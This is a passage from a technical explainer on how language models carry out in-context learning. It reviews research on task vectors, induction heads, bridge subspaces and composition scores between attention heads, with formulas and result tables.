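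The table gives GPT-J's accuracy on eight such combinations. Here Todd and colleagues counted every query, including those the model gets wrong when given examples. The middle column gives the accuracy with a vector extracted directly from examples of the combined task.

| Operation on the last item | Ten examples | Extracted vector | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First letter as a capital | 75% | 76% | 95% |
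| Word with a capital letter | 91% | 64% | 76% |
| Capital of a country | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Company behind a product | 35% | 30% | 41% |
| Past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Plural | 90% | 28% | 29% |
| Antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% |
| French translation | 45% | 16% | 6% |

In three cases the sum was more accurate than prompting with ten examples, and for capitals it nearly doubled the accuracy. The sum failed on antonyms and French, and did poorly on past tenses and plurals. French was the only task on which the sum did worse than the directly extracted vector, so addition doesn't explain most of these failures. GPT-J can put the last word of a list into the past tense after ten examples, but a single vector transfers little of that ability.

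Todd and colleagues suggest that selecting a word and transforming it involve separate mechanisms, which two vectors can trigger together. That is plausible, but each of the eight tasks selects a word by its position in a list and applies one transformation. None chains two transformations, such as translating a word into French and then making it plural. The order of the steps also doesn't matter, since picking the last country and finding its capital gives the same answer as finding all the capitals and picking the last.

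### A task vector as one blended example

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) proposes how the arrow's hidden state can contain a task. It conjectures that an inserted task vector works like a single example, formed as a weighted sum of the examples in the original prompt.

They derive this from linear-attention transformers, which omit the softmax. The prompt consists of pairs of vectors $(x_i, y_i)$, all related by the same unknown matrix, $y_i = Wx_i$. Earlier theoretical work showed that one attention layer can estimate the matrix and apply it to a query *x*:

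$$\hat y = W'x, \qquad W' \propto \sum_i y_i x_i^{\top}$$

Each example contributes one term to the estimate. Suppose the task vector contains only the blended pair $\tilde x = \sum_i \beta_i x_i$ and $\tilde y = \sum_i \beta_i y_i$, with weights $\beta_i$. Then a prompt with no other examples gives the estimate $W' \propto \tilde y\,\tilde x^{\top}$. This matrix has rank one, so all its outputs are multiples of $\tilde y$.

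Dong and colleagues point out that such a matrix can't handle a task that runs in both directions, such as switching the case of a letter, where "a" becomes "A" and "B" becomes "b". We would need $W'x = y$ and $W'y = x$ for the same pair. Since all outputs lie along one line, *y* must be a multiple of *x*, say $y = cx$. Then

$$x = W'y = c\,W'x = c\,y = c^2x$$

so *c* is 1 or −1. The only two-way tasks that a rank-one matrix can do are copying (*y* = *x*) and negation (*y* = −*x*).

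They tested the prediction on Llama-7B with prompts of ten examples:

| Task | One way, examples | One way, vector | Both ways, examples | Both ways, vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, A | 100% | 91% | 100% | 55% |
| go, going | 99% | 95% | 80% | 41% |
| dog, dogs | 88% | 78% | 76% | 51% |
| hello, ciao | 84% | 78% | 70% | 47% |
| hello, bonjour | 83% | 84% | 54% | 35% |

The clearest result is for letter case, where the model with the vector found the right letter but was close to chance at choosing upper or lower case. The French result is weaker evidence, because the model scored only 54% even with ten ordinary examples. Copying and antonyms were exceptions, as Dong and colleagues expected. The model scored 98% on copying and 73% on antonyms with the vector, compared with 100% and 83% with examples.

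Taken literally, though, the rank-one argument predicts too many failures. If every output were a multiple of one vector, the model couldn't turn France into Paris and Italy into Rome either, but task vectors do well on capitals. A real model must get the answer from the query and from knowledge stored in its weights.

A looser version of the argument avoids this problem. The example "a → A" is enough to suggest capital letters, but it fits both "make it a capital" and "switch the case". On this reading, antonyms are an exception because "give the opposite" is one instruction that works in both directions. This doesn't require the vectors for "happy" and "sad" to point in opposite directions, which seems unlikely for two words with so much in common.

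Other measurements support the idea of a blend. Dong and colleagues used gradients to estimate which attention links matter most, and found that the last arrow draws on all the example outputs at layer 12, just before the best layer for inserting the vector. Later examples influence the vector more than earlier ones. But the vector helps more than one ordinary example does. In Llama-13B, it scored 72.3% on average with no examples in the prompt, about the same as two examples without a vector (72.9%). This makes "a single demonstration" a loose description, but it doesn't refute the conjecture, because a blend of ten examples may well be more informative than any one of them.

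### Tasks that don't fit in one vector

Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, asked where in a prompt such vectors form. They gave Gemma 3 models prompts that alternated between "Q:" and "A:", saved the hidden state at each of these formatting tokens, and inserted it at the same token in a prompt without examples. For most tasks, the state from the colon just before the answer restored performance on the task, while states from the other tokens had almost no effect.

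Yet a linear probe on the hidden state at nearly every formatting token could identify which of 14 tasks the prompt demonstrated. Accuracy stayed high on tasks that shared their vocabulary, so distinctive words, such as country names, could explain only some of this. Task information is therefore another case where a probe can read something from a hidden state, but inserting that state elsewhere doesn't produce the behaviour.

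More examples generally improved the vectors, as you would expect if the vectors collect evidence from the prompt. The exceptions were two tasks that involve counting the colours or fruits in a short list. The models improved on these tasks with more examples, but even after 32 examples the vectors recovered less than half of the models' accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires the model to keep track of intermediate states, which a single vector may not capture.

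The representation of a task with several parts is spread over several tokens. When a prompt demonstrated a different operation for each of several words, the vector at the colon mainly supported the first operation. Vectors for the later operations formed at the commas between the answers, but inserting only the comma vectors didn't restore the full task. Most of these experiments changed one token at one layer, so inserting vectors in several places at once might recover more of the task.

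A single task vector can also have several parts. In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) tried to split Gemma-1 2B's task vectors into directions from a sparse autoencoder. The usual encoder gave many irrelevant directions, probably because a task vector is an average over prompts, unlike the hidden states the encoder was designed for. They adjusted the coefficients to use as few directions as possible while keeping the vector's effect on the model's answers, which removed about 70% of the directions.

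Some of the remaining directions had a recognisable role. One is active at "and" in the phrase "hot and cold", just before the antonym. Several translation tasks share a direction, and another direction apparently encodes the language. Kharlapenko and colleagues also found directions that are active earlier in the prompt, where an example completes the task. Disabling these directions also disabled the ones that carry out the task at the arrow. The shared translation direction partly supports the idea that task vectors are sums of reusable parts. But the procedure searches for combinations that work, so it doesn't show that the model builds its vectors from exactly these parts.

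Task vectors don't always form. In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch to infer a linear function of a few numbers from examples. In a three-layer model, inserting a task vector reduced the mean squared error from about 1.2, the level of random guessing, to about 0.25. Putting the examples in the prompt still gave a lower error. In deeper models the vectors were less distinct, and the task information seemed to spread across layers.

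The format mattered too. Yang and colleagues found no task vectors when they put an arrow-like token between input and output, but Dong and colleagues derived and observed them at that token in their linear models. The two groups also used different kinds of attention and position information, so it is unclear which difference explains the conflicting results. Yang and colleagues suspect that large pretrained models use the arrow because they have learned what it means, while in a small model trained from scratch it is only a placeholder.

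### Negation

Anyone who understands "The cat didn't chase the dog" also understands "The dog didn't chase the cat". Philosophers and linguists call this ability systematicity. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) test whether a single vector can hold the operations that understanding negation requires. They don't add vectors together, so their results concern the operations that composition would combine, not whether combining them works.

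The sentences came from reviews, and the model had to find either the negation word or the part of the sentence that it negates. In "I do not call customer service often", these are "not" and "call customer service often". The vectors were extracted from ten-example prompts and tested on sentences that the model had answered correctly with examples. They reached about 90% accuracy in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3-4B for finding the negation word, but between 0% and 50% for finding the negated part, depending on the model and the answer format.

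The good result is slightly below a simple baseline. With ten examples in the prompt, the two models found the negation word in 62% and 64.3% of all sentences, while the baseline scored 64.7%. A model could find the word by learning to pick out "not", "no" and "n't", without representing what negation does to a sentence.

Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest two possible causes for the poor result on the negated part. Answers of several words may be hard to induce with a vector, or the models may not have learned the concept. Answer length can't be the whole explanation, because the vectors barely helped GPT-J even when it only had to give the last word of the negated part. Qwen3-4B bracketed the negated words correctly in 69.8% of sentences after ten examples, so it had learned something about the task that the vectors didn't transfer.

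### Adding tasks and chaining them

A prompt can also demonstrate several tasks at once. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, mixed 20 examples of each of four addition tasks, with answers in digits, English, French or Spanish. When they asked Llama-3 70B for 91 + 83, it assigned probabilities between 0.11 and 0.52 to the four correct answers. A small model trained only on prompts with one task each could also divide its probability in this way.

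In Llama-3 8B, the task vector from a mixed prompt lay roughly between the vectors for the separate tasks. Xiong and colleagues therefore tried to recreate the mixture by inserting a weighted average:

$$v = \lambda\, v_{\text{German}} + (1-\lambda)\, v_{\text{Italian}}$$

When given a number to write out, the model assigned some probability to the German word and some to the Italian one. It assigned more probability to irrelevant words than it did after a real mixture of examples, so averaging explains only part of the effect.

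With the two task vectors combined, the model divided its probability between two translations of the same number. It did not compose the tasks, which would have meant translating the number into German and then translating the German word into Italian.

Composition also has an order, and addition doesn't. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) includes adding 10 and doubling among its pairs of functions. Starting from 699, adding 10 first gives 1418, while doubling first gives 1408. But

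$$v_{+10} + v_{\times 2} = v_{\times 2} + v_{+10}$$

so adding both vectors at the same place produces the same hidden state whichever order you intend. The model's most likely answer can be right for one order at most. You could try adding the vectors at different layers, or extract one vector from examples of the full two-step task, but then the order comes from the choice of layers or from the examples, not from the sum.

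Todd and colleagues' sums avoid this problem because selecting a list item and transforming it can happen in either order. Their successes are good evidence that GPT-J has partly separate settings for which word to use and what to do with it, and that new combinations of these settings can work. The later layers might then compute "France" first and use it to compute "Paris", which would be genuine composition, or they might reach "Paris" another way. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these cases, so researchers have to find the intermediate answer in the hidden states and identify the component that uses it.

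## How two attention layers copy a pattern

Copying is the operation for which researchers have come closest to identifying both the component that produces an intermediate result and the component that uses it. Given "A B C … A B", a language model tends to continue with C, even if A, B and C are random tokens that never occurred together in its training text. Two attention heads in different layers are enough to do this.

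### A previous-token head and an induction head

To predict C, the model has to find the earlier B and output the token after it. The useful clue is that B came just before C, but C's embedding doesn't contain this. A head in an early layer adds it. This previous-token head attends from every position to the one before and writes information about that token to the residual stream. For the prompt "A B C D A B", the hidden states then contain the following:

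| Position | Own token | Added by the previous-token head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | – |
| 2 | B | preceded by A |
| 3 | C | preceded by B |
| 4 | D | preceded by C |
| 5 | A | preceded by D |
| 6 | B | preceded by A |

At position 6, the current token is B. A head in a later layer, the induction head, has a QK circuit that matches this B to positions marked "preceded by B", and only position 3 has that mark. The head's OV circuit then copies the token at position 3, which raises the score for C.

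In formulas, the previous-token head changes the hidden state at position 3 from $x_C$ to $x_C + W_{OV}^{(1)}x_B$, where the superscript gives the layer. The induction head's score for that position is then, up to scaling,

$$x_B^{\top} W_{QK}^{(2)}\big(x_C + W_{OV}^{(1)} x_B\big) = x_B^{\top} W_{QK}^{(2)} x_C \;+\; x_B^{\top}\big(W_{QK}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)}\big)\, x_B$$

The second term compares the current token with the token before C. It should be large when they match, whatever the token is. (The formula leaves out what the previous-token head adds at position 6.) Elhage and colleagues call this key composition, because the earlier head changes the key, the side of the comparison that belongs to the position being looked up.

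*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current or recent tokens, and its output must raise the scores of the tokens it attends to. The definition doesn't require a previous-token head, so a head in a large model can qualify even if it finds the right position in another way. Olsson and colleagues chose this definition because tracing the mechanism through the weights is much harder in models with many layers and feed-forward blocks.

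Together, the two heads carry out a rule in the sense used here. The first head needs only token positions, the second needs only to detect that two tokens are equal, and neither needs a stored list of which token follows which. Olsson and colleagues therefore expect the heads to work on out-of-distribution text, as long as patterns from early in the text still hold later. If B had occurred twice, followed once by C and once by D, matching on B alone would split the second head's attention between C and D.

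### Why one attention layer fails

Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in attention-only models with two layers but not in those with one. The formula above explains why. In a one-layer model, no earlier layer has changed the hidden state at C, so the attention score contains only the first term, $x_B^{\top}W_{QK}\,x_C$, which has the same value whether the token before C was B or D.

The head could easily attend to the earlier B instead, since the two tokens are identical, but it could only copy B from there because the hidden state contains nothing about C. Adding more heads to the same layer doesn't help, because they work in parallel and none can use another's output.

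A one-layer model can imitate copying in special cases. If the second copy always began 20 positions after the first, a head could look back 19 positions and copy the token there. If "Granny" usually preceded "Susie" in the training text, a head could learn to attend from one to the other. Researchers therefore have to vary both the distance and the tokens to find out whether a model has learned the general rule.

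### Learning the rule from random sequences

In a 2025 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Song and colleagues trained small models on sequences of 64 tokens. They drew the tokens independently from a vocabulary of 64, following a power law, so some tokens were much more common than others. They then made a random segment of 10 to 19 tokens appear twice in each sequence, at random places that didn't overlap.

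The main model has two attention layers with one head each, hidden states of 64 dimensions and no feed-forward blocks. Every training step uses 50 new sequences. The out-of-distribution test changes the length of the repeated segment to 25 tokens and makes all tokens equally common. The error rate covers only the second copy, excluding its first five tokens because the model needs some evidence that a repeat has begun.

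At first the two-layer model learns only which tokens are common, so its error falls on sequences like the training data but not on the out-of-distribution test. Near step 2,000, after about 100,000 sequences, both errors drop sharply. The one-layer model never reaches this stage. After 20,000 steps, its predicted probabilities are almost identical to the power law, even on test sequences where all tokens are equally common.

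The trained two-layer model makes fewer errors on the out-of-distribution test than on familiar data. Song and colleagues attribute this to the longer segment, which gives a stronger signal. The change of distribution probably helps too. Tokens repeat by accident least often when all are equally common, so an induction head has fewer false matches. The test shows that the model no longer depends on the token frequencies it was trained on, but it isn't harder in every respect.

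To see what the two heads do, Song and colleagues measure where they attend. The previous-token score is the average attention weight from each position to the one before, calculated on random tokens. The induction score is the average weight from each token in the second copy to the token that should come next. If the copies are *D* positions apart, these scores average

$$A_{t,\,t-1} \qquad\text{and}\qquad A_{t,\,t-D+1}$$

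The previous-token score of the first layer's head and the induction score of the second layer's head both rise at the same time as the error falls. The first head scores high even though the tokens are random, so it must be using position. The second head scores high on the out-of-distribution sequences. Three larger models, one with feed-forward blocks and the others with four or eight layers, show similar sudden drops in error.

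The model learns the rule only if the training data are varied enough. In another version of the experiment, the repeated segments come from a fixed pool rather than being new each time. As the pool shrinks from 1,000 segments to 750, the model needs more steps to generalize. With fewer than about 740, it does not learn the rule within 20,000 steps. It may memorize the segments instead, and with small pools its error on familiar data can still be low. The attention patterns of a model trained on 100 segments don't follow the repetition at all.

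A pool of 740 is a tiny fraction of the possible segments, so the model doesn't need to see most cases to learn the rule. The number depends on this model and on the limit of 20,000 steps, and a longer run might have succeeded with a smaller pool.

### Why the two heads appear together

The sudden change also occurs in models trained on ordinary text. Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and found an early bump in the training loss of every model with more than one layer. During this period, induction heads form and the models become much better at using earlier text to predict later tokens. When the researchers changed the architecture to shift the timing of the bump, the formation of induction heads and the improvement in prediction shifted too. The researchers describe the evidence for large models as mainly correlational, since other abilities could develop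 during the same period.

Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, remove most of what complicates natural text. Their tokens are random vectors $e_1, \dots, e_T$ with no vocabulary behind them. The last vector in the sequence, *q*, is a noisy version of one earlier vector at a random position *s*, and the model has to output a noisy version of the vector after it:

$$q = M e_s + \text{noise}, \qquad \text{target} = W e_{s+1} + \text{noise}$$

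The matrices *M* and *W* are fixed. All the context vectors come from the same distribution, so only the correlation with *q* identifies the right one. The vectors are new in each sequence, so the model has no pairs to memorise, unlike a model trained repeatedly on the same few hundred segments.

Again the loss stays flat and then drops, and the previous-token and induction scores rise to nearly 1 during the drop. Gonon and colleagues varied the depth from 2 to 32 layers and the context length up to 1,024. Poor settings delayed or prevented the change, but every model that solved the task had high scores for both kinds of head. State-space models and other networks without attention did substantially worse with a similar training budget.

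They then froze the attention blocks of a trained model and fitted only new input and output layers to Omniglot, a dataset of handwritten characters. The model quickly learned the new task. The frozen heads therefore do not depend on the Gaussian data they were trained on, although the new input layer can help by turning the characters into vectors that suit the heads.

For a simplified attention model, Gonon and colleagues also prove that no finite weights minimise the squared error when the sequences satisfy a geometric condition, which random data meet with high probability. They show that if gradient descent drives the error towards zero and certain further conditions hold, the weights keep growing at a logarithmic rate and their direction converges to the one that separates the matching position from the others by the widest margin. As the weights grow, the softmax puts increasing attention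 on the match.

Jiang and colleagues used a similar widest-margin argument to explain why different word pairs share a concept direction. Here the argument explains why attention sharpens in a model already on its way to solving the task, but not why the loss stays flat for so long before it drops.

### Two scores for how well the heads fit

Song and colleagues use two scores, computed from the weights alone, to measure how well the previous-token head's output fits what the induction head reads.

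Both concern the product that appeared in the attention formula, $P = W_{QK}^{(2)}W_{OV}^{(1)}$. If *P* were a positive multiple of the identity matrix, the term $x_B^{\top}P\,x_B$ would be large for every token, while $x_B^{\top}P\,x_D$ would be small for two tokens with nearly perpendicular embeddings. The diagonal score measures how far the diagonal entries of *P* stand out from the rest:

$$z = \frac{\operatorname{mean}(P_{ii}) - \operatorname{mean}(P_{ij})}{\operatorname{std}(P_{ij})}$$

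The second mean and the standard deviation cover all entries, including the diagonal. For the identity matrix in 64 dimensions, the score is about 7.9.

The subspace matching score instead compares where the first head writes with where the second head reads. A singular value decomposition splits a matrix into perpendicular input directions, perpendicular output directions and a strength for each pair. Take the ten strongest output directions of $W_{OV}^{(1)}$ as the columns of *V*. Take the ten strongest input directions of $W_{QK}^{(2)}$, on the key side, as the columns of *U*. The score is

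$$\sigma_{\max}(U^{\top}V) = \max_{\lVert a\rVert = \lVert b\rVert = 1} (Ua)^{\top}(Vb)$$

This is the largest cosine between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. It is 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if they share at least one direction. Both scores rise abruptly in the small model when it learns to copy.

The two scores detect different failures. Suppose the first head writes A and B as perpendicular vectors in a plane, and the second head reads from the same plane but matches a current B with the vector for A. The subspace score is 1, but the model copies the token that followed A instead of the one that followed B. Song and colleagues therefore also check, for each token in the vocabulary, whether *P* scores its embedding higher with itself than with any other token's embedding.

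### What counts as a high score

A subspace score is hard to interpret without knowing what chance would produce. Two random directions in GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, but the score searches all combinations of ten directions on each side for the best pair. For two random *r*-dimensional subspaces of a large *d*-dimensional space, the result approaches

$$2\sqrt{\frac{r}{d}\Big(1-\frac{r}{d}\Big)}$$

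With *r* = 10 and *d* = 768, this gives 0.23, and the average for subspaces this small is slightly lower, about 0.2. A score of 0.2 in GPT-2 is therefore not evidence of matching.

The small copying model has only 64 dimensions, so ten-dimensional subspaces fill much more of the space. The formula gives 0.73, and the average is about 0.67. The score therefore starts at about 0.67 before the model has learned anything and can rise by only about 0.33.

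One shared direction is also enough for a perfect score, even if the other nine on each side have nothing in common. Song and colleagues tried an alternative that averages over all ten directions, $\big(\tfrac{1}{r}\sum_j \sigma_j^2\big)^{1/2}$, where $\sigma_j$ are the singular values of $U^{\top}V$. With this average, a single shared direction would score only about 0.32, below the chance level of 0.40 in 64 dimensions. The curves looked similar with this average and with subspaces of 5, 15 or 20 dimensions, so the result doesn't depend on one direction that happens to be shared.

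The scores also differ in how they respond to a change of coordinates. A rotation *Q* of the residual stream preserves angles, so the subspace score stays the same. But it turns *P* into $QPQ^{\top}$, which can change the diagonal score. In two dimensions, take a matrix that keeps the first coordinate and deletes the second, then rotate it by 45 degrees:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5\\ -0.5 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

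The score rises from 0.58 to 1, although both matrices describe the same operation. This is probably a small problem in practice. A rotation preserves the sum of the diagonal entries and the sum of all squared entries, so it can change the score only by changing the average of all entries. If that average is close to zero before and after the rotation, as you would expect in a large matrix without a special pattern, the score hardly changes.

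In many recent models, a position-dependent rotation makes $W_{QK}$ vary with the distance between two tokens. Song and colleagues simplify this by computing both scores with the matrix for distance zero. They repeated the measurements in the small model for distances of 5, 10, 15 and 20 and saw no significant difference.

### The common bridge representation hypothesis

A large model has many previous-token heads and many induction heads, spread over different layers. Each pair could in principle have a private subspace. The common bridge representation hypothesis is the claim that they share one. In its ideal form, every relevant early head *j* and every relevant later head *k* satisfy

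$$\mathcal{V} = \operatorname{span}(W_{OV,j}) = \operatorname{span}(W_{QK,k}^{\top})$$

The first span contains everything head *j* can write, and the second contains everything head *k* can read on the key side. $\mathcal{V}$ is the bridge subspace, which for copying would contain the intermediate result "preceded by B" at the position of C.

Song and colleagues also describe a less strict version, in which each weight matrix has a shared part and some noise:

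$$W_{OV,j} = V U^{\top} + \text{noise}, \qquad W_{QK,k} = U V^{\top} + \text{noise}$$

*U* and *V* each have *r* perpendicular columns of length 1. The early heads take the part of a token's vector along the columns of *U* and write it along the columns of *V*. The later heads read it from *V* and compare it with the part of the current token's vector along the columns of *U*. Without the noise, the product of the two matrices is $UU^{\top}$, so the later heads compare the two tokens only in the *r* dimensions spanned by the columns of *U*. The product's diagonal score is about $\sqrt{r}$, so a score of 2.3 corresponds to roughly five shared dimensions.

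If this version is right, you should be able to exchange the QK matrices of the relevant later heads without much harm, because these heads all have the same shared part. The heads should also need only the *r* dimensions of the bridge.

In a talk titled *Can LLMs solve compositional tasks?* (2025), Zhong suggests that hidden states contain "rule subspaces" for copying and other composed rules, alongside subspaces for concepts. He labels this speculative. The name can mislead, because the bridge subspace holds the intermediate result, not the rule. The result is useful for copying because of how the two heads write and read it.

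### Shuffling heads and cutting out the bridge

To test the hypothesis in pretrained models, Song and colleagues rank all heads by their previous-token and induction scores on repeated blocks of 25 random tokens. From the top heads, they keep up to ten of each kind that form a pair with a diagonal score of at least 2.3. The models must then predict the third copy of a random segment that has already appeared twice.

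The first test permutes the QK matrices among the selected induction heads, so that a head in layer 5 might receive the matrix of a head in layer 7. This reduces the probability of the correct token only slightly. Replacing them with matrices from other, randomly chosen heads reduces it much more. Doing the same with the OV matrices of the previous-token heads gives the same result.

The second test needs an estimate of the bridge subspace. Song and colleagues stack the QK matrices of the selected induction heads and take the *r* strongest input directions of the stack. With these as the columns of *V*, they edit a quarter of all heads, the ones with the highest induction scores, in one of two ways:

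$$\text{keep: } W_{QK} \leftarrow W_{QK}VV^{\top} \qquad\qquad \text{remove: } W_{QK} \leftarrow W_{QK}(I - VV^{\top})$$

After the first edit, the heads can use only what lies in the bridge subspace when they look up a position. After the second, they can use everything except that. The estimated subspaces are small compared with the hidden states:

| Model | Hidden-state dimensions | Bridge dimensions | Induction heads selected | Previous-token heads selected |
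|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Gemma-7B | 3,072 | 150 | 7 | 9 |
| Llama2-7B | 4,096 | 200 | 10 | 4 |
| Mistral-7B | 4,096 | 200 | 6 | 2 |
| Falcon-7B | 4,544 | 220 | 10 | 1 |

Removing the subspace greatly reduces copying accuracy, while keeping only the subspace reduces it only slightly. Song and colleagues report similar results for three other tasks, including the task of naming the person who receives the milk.

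For GPT-2, the test that keeps the subspace is good evidence that the heads share it. Each head reads from 64 dimensions, so ten heads with unrelated subspaces would read from up to 640, and fifty dimensions could not be enough for all of them. The edit also covers 36 of GPT-2's 144 heads, so the subspace works for more heads than the ten used to find it.

Removing the subspace is a less informative test of the hypothesis, because *V* contains the directions to which the selected induction heads respond most strongly. Deleting them would disable those heads even if every previous-token head wrote somewhere else. The evidence that the early heads write into this subspace comes mainly from the two weight scores, and the projections don't test it separately.

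### Where equality breaks down

Song and colleagues don't expect the equation for $\mathcal{V}$ to hold exactly in a trained model, and their choice of dimensions makes that impossible in some cases. Llama2-7B divides its 4,096 dimensions among 32 heads, so each head can read from or write to at most 128 dimensions and can't span a bridge subspace of 200. At most, one can say that each head uses part of a common region, with enough overlap that exchanging heads does little damage.

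In some models, the architecture produces part of the sharing. All the heads in one layer of Falcon-7B use the same key matrix, and its ten selected induction heads are all in layer 5, so they necessarily read from the same 64 dimensions. Mistral-7B shares each key matrix among four neighbouring heads, and its six selected induction heads use only two different key matrices. These two models therefore provide little evidence about whether training leads separate heads to a common subspace. The shuffling test is also uninformative for early heads in Falcon, because only one was selected and there are no others to swap it with.

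The test only included heads that copy random tokens and whose weights fit each other well, so it isn't surprising that they share a format. The existence of this format is still a real finding about copying, but it gives little information about other compositions, such as finding the country of the Eiffel Tower and then that country's capital. Those may use different heads, or the feed-forward blocks may compute part of the answer.

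Song and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain how the bridge subspace emerges during training. Gonon and colleagues' theory doesn't explain this either. It describes how a simplified model learns to select one match, but not why a dozen heads in different layers would learn to use the same directions.

### Narrower channels in GPT-2

Other researchers have looked for shared subspaces starting from heads whose function they already knew. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) studies the circuit that GPT-2 Small uses in the task where John hands Mary some milk. One head detects that "John" occurs twice. Inhibition heads then make a mover head, which copies names to the output, attend less to "John", so it copies "Mary".

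They begin with the composition score that Elhage and colleagues introduced, which measures how strongly a reading matrix *R* responds to what a writing matrix *W* produces:

$$\frac{\lVert R\,W\rVert_F}{\lVert R\rVert_F\,\lVert W\rVert_F}$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. For whole heads in GPT-2, the score was too noisy to be useful. Pairs of heads known to work together did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

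Merullo and colleagues therefore split each head's matrix into its 64 components, each with one input direction and one output direction, and scored them separately, which made the pattern much clearer. For communication with the mover head, one component of an inhibition head in layer 8 scored five standard deviations above that inhibition head's average. Each inhibition head sends its signal mainly through one or two components, and the head that detects the duplicate uses two.

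Deleting the top component from a single inhibition head usually weakened the effect on the mover head's attention by 7–14%. This reduction is modest, but each test changed only one of the four inhibition heads that contribute. Setting a head's output to different points along its one-dimensional channel had a larger effect. Moving the output one way shifted the mover head's attention away from the first name, and moving it the other way shifted attention away from the second, whatever the names were.

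This signal carries the same kind of information as the name-order direction that Makelov and colleagues found by optimisation, but here the direction came from the weights, without any training to produce the desired answer. Patching the channel between prompts with different name orders removed 97.5% of the average gap between the right and wrong names and flipped 35% of the answers.

The channels can also run out of capacity. In another task, the prompt lists several objects and then repeats all but one, and the model has to name the missing object. Merullo and colleagues moved the inhibition heads' output through a three-dimensional space and found that the mover head attended to each object in a different region. With nine or ten objects, the regions became small and started to break up. The unmodified model is also worse at long lists.

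Placing the signal in the region for the correct object raised accuracy on lists of three from 64% to 86%. On lists of eight, accuracy rose to about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieved on lists of four. This required knowing where the answer was in the list, so it isn't a way to improve the model in use. But it shows that a few dimensions can control which item a model retrieves, and that the limited space contributes to its errors.

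An earlier attention head can affect a later head's queries, keys or values. Merullo and colleagues tested one example of each. They found channels of one or two dimensions in the query and value examples, but not in the key example, the link between previous-token heads and induction heads that copying depends on.

The difference makes sense if the number of dimensions depends on the message. "Avoid the first name" can be encoded in one number, while "preceded by B" has to distinguish B from about 50,000 other tokens. If a model gave each token a random direction in a plane, a third of the other tokens would lie within 60 degrees of B, and the induction head would often confuse them with B. In 50 dimensions, fewer than one in 250 would lie that close, by the bound from Garg and colleagues. A bridge subspace of 50 dimensions or more is therefore plausible for copying, and the failure to find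 a one- or two-dimensional channel isn't evidence against a subspace of that size.

### A map of every possible connection

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, applies the composition score to all pairs of components, including feed-forward neurons, in seven models. The paper's main addition is an exact chance level for the score. If you rotate one side of a pair at random, the expected square of the score is 1/*d*, regardless of the strengths of the individual directions. Wang also derives the variance, which makes it possible to measure how unusual each pair's score is.

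The square of the score can also be written as a weighted average of squared cosines:

$$C^2 = \sum_{k,\ell} p_k\, q_\ell\, \cos^2\theta_{k\ell}$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of the reader's total squared strength in its *k*-th direction, $q_\ell$ is the writer's share in its *ℓ*-th direction, and $\theta_{k\ell}$ is the angle between the two directions. Two heads therefore score high only if the directions they use most are close together. The subspace matching score instead weights the ten strongest directions on each side equally and depends only on the best match.

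Between 70% and 89% of head pairs have an alignment far from that of random matrices. Some are much more aligned, and others are less aligned, as if training had kept them apart. In the Pythia models, the strongest connections appear within the first thousand training steps, and the below-chance alignment develops later. Since most pairs differ from chance, comparing a particular pair with random subspaces is too easy a test. Song and colleagues also compare their selected heads with random heads from the same model, which is a better baseline.

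Unlike Merullo and colleagues, Wang can recover known induction circuits from the strongest scores between whole heads. The map also groups closely connected heads into communities. One community contains all five known induction heads and two of the three heads that copy names in the task with Mary and John. Disabling this community removes 94.7% of the model's ability to copy from the prompt.

Wang then combines the scores of all heads to find a two-dimensional subspace of the residual stream. Deleting it from six models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters removes 82–96% of their ability to continue repeated patterns. This subspace has far fewer dimensions than the bridge subspaces of Song and colleagues, and by the argument about 60 degrees it is too small to identify the previous token. It more likely holds something that the heads need for every token, such as information about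 position. A subspace can therefore be necessary for copying without carrying the content being copied.

As Wang notes, a model's weights show which channels it could use, but not what passes through them on a given text. For example, one of the previous-token heads that Song and colleagues selected in GPT-2 is in layer 9 and matches at least one induction head well enough to pass the cutoff. But that head can't send information to any of the selected induction heads, because none is in a later layer. Llama2-7B has a similar case in layer 15. Such matches may come from a format that many heads share. Researchers have to run a model on other tasks and disable the heads to find out which connections it relies on, and whether it needs them for anything besides repeating random tokens.

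## Removing attention heads during in-context learning

Induction heads can copy random tokens. To find out whether pretrained models need these heads for more realistic tasks, researchers switch the heads off and check which answers change. Song and colleagues did this on three tasks with eight models of roughly 7 to 11 billion parameters.

### Names, labels and arbitrary symbols

In the simplest of the three tasks, the prompt lists ten lower-case words, then the first eight again in capitals, and the model has to continue with the last two in capitals. Song and colleagues call this fuzzy copying, because "fox" and "FOX" are different tokens. The second task is indirect object identification, the name task with Mary, John and the milk. The third is classification by example. The prompt lists 20 objects, each labelled as a sport, a plant or an animal, and the model has to label one more.

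Song and colleagues also wrote versions of the last two tasks in which arbitrary symbols replace the names or labels. Shortened prompts look like this:

| Task | Prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy copying | bear snake fox BEAR SNAKE | FOX |
| Names | Anna and Tom went out. Anna gave a ball to | Tom |
| Names as symbols | #& and @% went out. #& gave a ball to | @% |
| Labels | horse is animal, oak is plant, wolf is | animal |
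| Labels as symbols | horse is #&, oak is @%, wolf is | #& |

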